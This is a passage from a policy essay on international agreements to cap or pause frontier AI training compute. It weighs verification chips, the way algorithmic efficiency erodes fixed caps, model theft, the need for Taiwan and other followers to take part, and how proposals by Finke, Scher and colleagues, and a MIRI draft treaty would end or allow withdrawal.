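The same reasoning applies to the choice between chips that only report their activity and chips that block forbidden work. If chips block forbidden work and one state secretly finds a way around the restrictions, its rivals' chips remain restricted, which raises *q*. If the chips also need regular updates that every major state must sign, the cheater could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. With chips that only report, the other states can respond as soon as they detect a breach. *International Security Applications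 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore concludes that verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

### Why a cap on compute doesn't stay narrow

A cap limits how many operations developers use but not how much they get from each one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after two years a run at a fixed cap would achieve what would have taken about nine times as much compute when the cap began.

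| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | H100s then needed to match 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.9 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.8 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 0.4 |

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so 6 is slightly above it. Their data end in 2023, and developers have since begun using AI to help with the research, which may have sped up progress. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain appeared only at large scale and that small models improved far more slowly, so a low cap might lose its effect more slowly than a high one. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal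 to about two years of normal progress.

The parties could lower the cap by two-thirds every year, which would cancel out a threefold yearly gain. If the true gain were 1.8-fold, the effective limit would fall to 36% of its original level after two years. If it were sixfold, the effective limit would quadruple in the same period. The threshold for registering chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years at the central estimate, and inspectors would soon be looking for consumers' computers.

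This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI algorithms. They estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A research ban is therefore a weak issue, and adding it to a package would use up slack.

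*Chip production* could be added to the agenda next. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring factories and banning research into more efficient AI chips, which use less electricity and are easier to hide. A pause adds another reason to limit chip production, because growth in compute shortens the time to respond in Gan's model. Freezing the number and quality of chips would prevent this, but it would also restrict a large industry with many customers who have no interest in frontier AI.

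A state could also steal a model without breaking a cap, because theft requires no training. In Gan's calibration, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3 months. A leader would therefore have good reason to demand a promise not to steal models.

Such a promise is hard to verify even with specially designed chips. If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single tampered chip. They would therefore be more likely to detect the training of a banned model, which takes many chips, than the copying of a model out of a secure system, which might take only one.

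*Deployment* raises a similar problem. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft lets people continue to use these models but limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP. Developers can get better answers by giving a trained model more computing time, which a training cap doesn't cover. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, the parties would need to control its use.

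These pressures resemble those that shifted competition from launchers to warheads after SALT I. The parties to a compute cap could leave it unchanged and accept the loopholes. Such a cap might be stable for years, but largely because it would restrain them less each year.

### Whether two states are enough

The United States and China could register or report their own compute without involving anyone else, but the record would have gaps because Chinese companies have rented computing power in third countries. The United States tried to restrict this practice with its rule of November 2026. A useful register would therefore have to include the countries that host these data centres, or at least draw on their records.

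The two governments also need the cooperation of chip suppliers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reported in April 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and without its production records, inspectors couldn't easily tell whether a state had declared all its chips. If suppliers sold freely to buyers outside the agreement, a cap or pause could fail even if both leading states complied.

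China would object to Taiwan joining a compute agreement as a state, but Taiwan might not have to join as one. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

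Whether other AI developers must join depends on how long the restraint lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, though that developer might take longer if it relied heavily on copying the leaders, as Gan's follower does. A one-year pause could therefore work with two parties, but a five-year pause would require the fast followers to join or be denied chips.

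Better algorithms increase the number of states that matter to an agreement, as well as the number of issues. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Many more governments and companies could afford and hide that many chips.

The MIRI draft is meant to include many states under the same limits, but it would leave the main decisions to the United States and China, each with a veto. Keeping the central bargain between two parties makes the rules quicker to change. But other states would give up frontier AI without a vote, so they would stay only if the benefits or the threat of sanctions were large enough. Giving vetoes to more states would increase their say but also create more ways to hold up a decision. If chip updates needed two signatures out of three, any two signatories could refuse until the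 third made concessions.

### How the limits would end

Finke also starts from a cap on training compute but proposes different parties and a different ending.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | NATO members and China, with some weaker AI developers outside | The United States and China, then as many states as possible |
| Length | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
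| How the limits are relaxed | A new organisation proposes conditions and the parties must agree to them | A technical body proposes changes, which the United States or China can veto |
| If the parties can't agree | The agreement ends unless they extend it | The existing limits continue |

Finke's terms give the parties a deadline for deciding what would make further development safe. But a state that wants to resume development can wait for the deadline, and companies can prepare for it. Under the MIRI draft, waiting achieves nothing, but a state that benefits from the limits could refuse to relax them even after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for relaxing the limits, such as a research field with years of success at making AI safe, but governments could disagree about whether the field had met that condition. None of the eight treaties or treaty regimes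 that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement.

Neither length fits easily with Gan's example, where the pause is 18.9 months, less than a third of Finke's five years. The comparison is rough because a cap that allows some progress differs from a full pause. But a long agreement would probably need monitoring to become cheaper or better as compute grew.

Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawals that extraordinary events require is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. Such withdrawals are mainly meant for a case where an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to match the parties, who might then need to resume training to stay ahead.

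Clauses that allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events" leave room for dispute over which events qualify. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other parties still disagree about whether it legally left. A notice period also protects the other parties only against a state that leaves openly, and a state that plans to exceed the agreement's limits would do better to stay in and cheat.

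Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Bringing in the fast followers would therefore remove the main reason for letting anyone leave. In this respect, a compute agreement with more parties could be more stable than one between two, provided the parties could still monitor one another.
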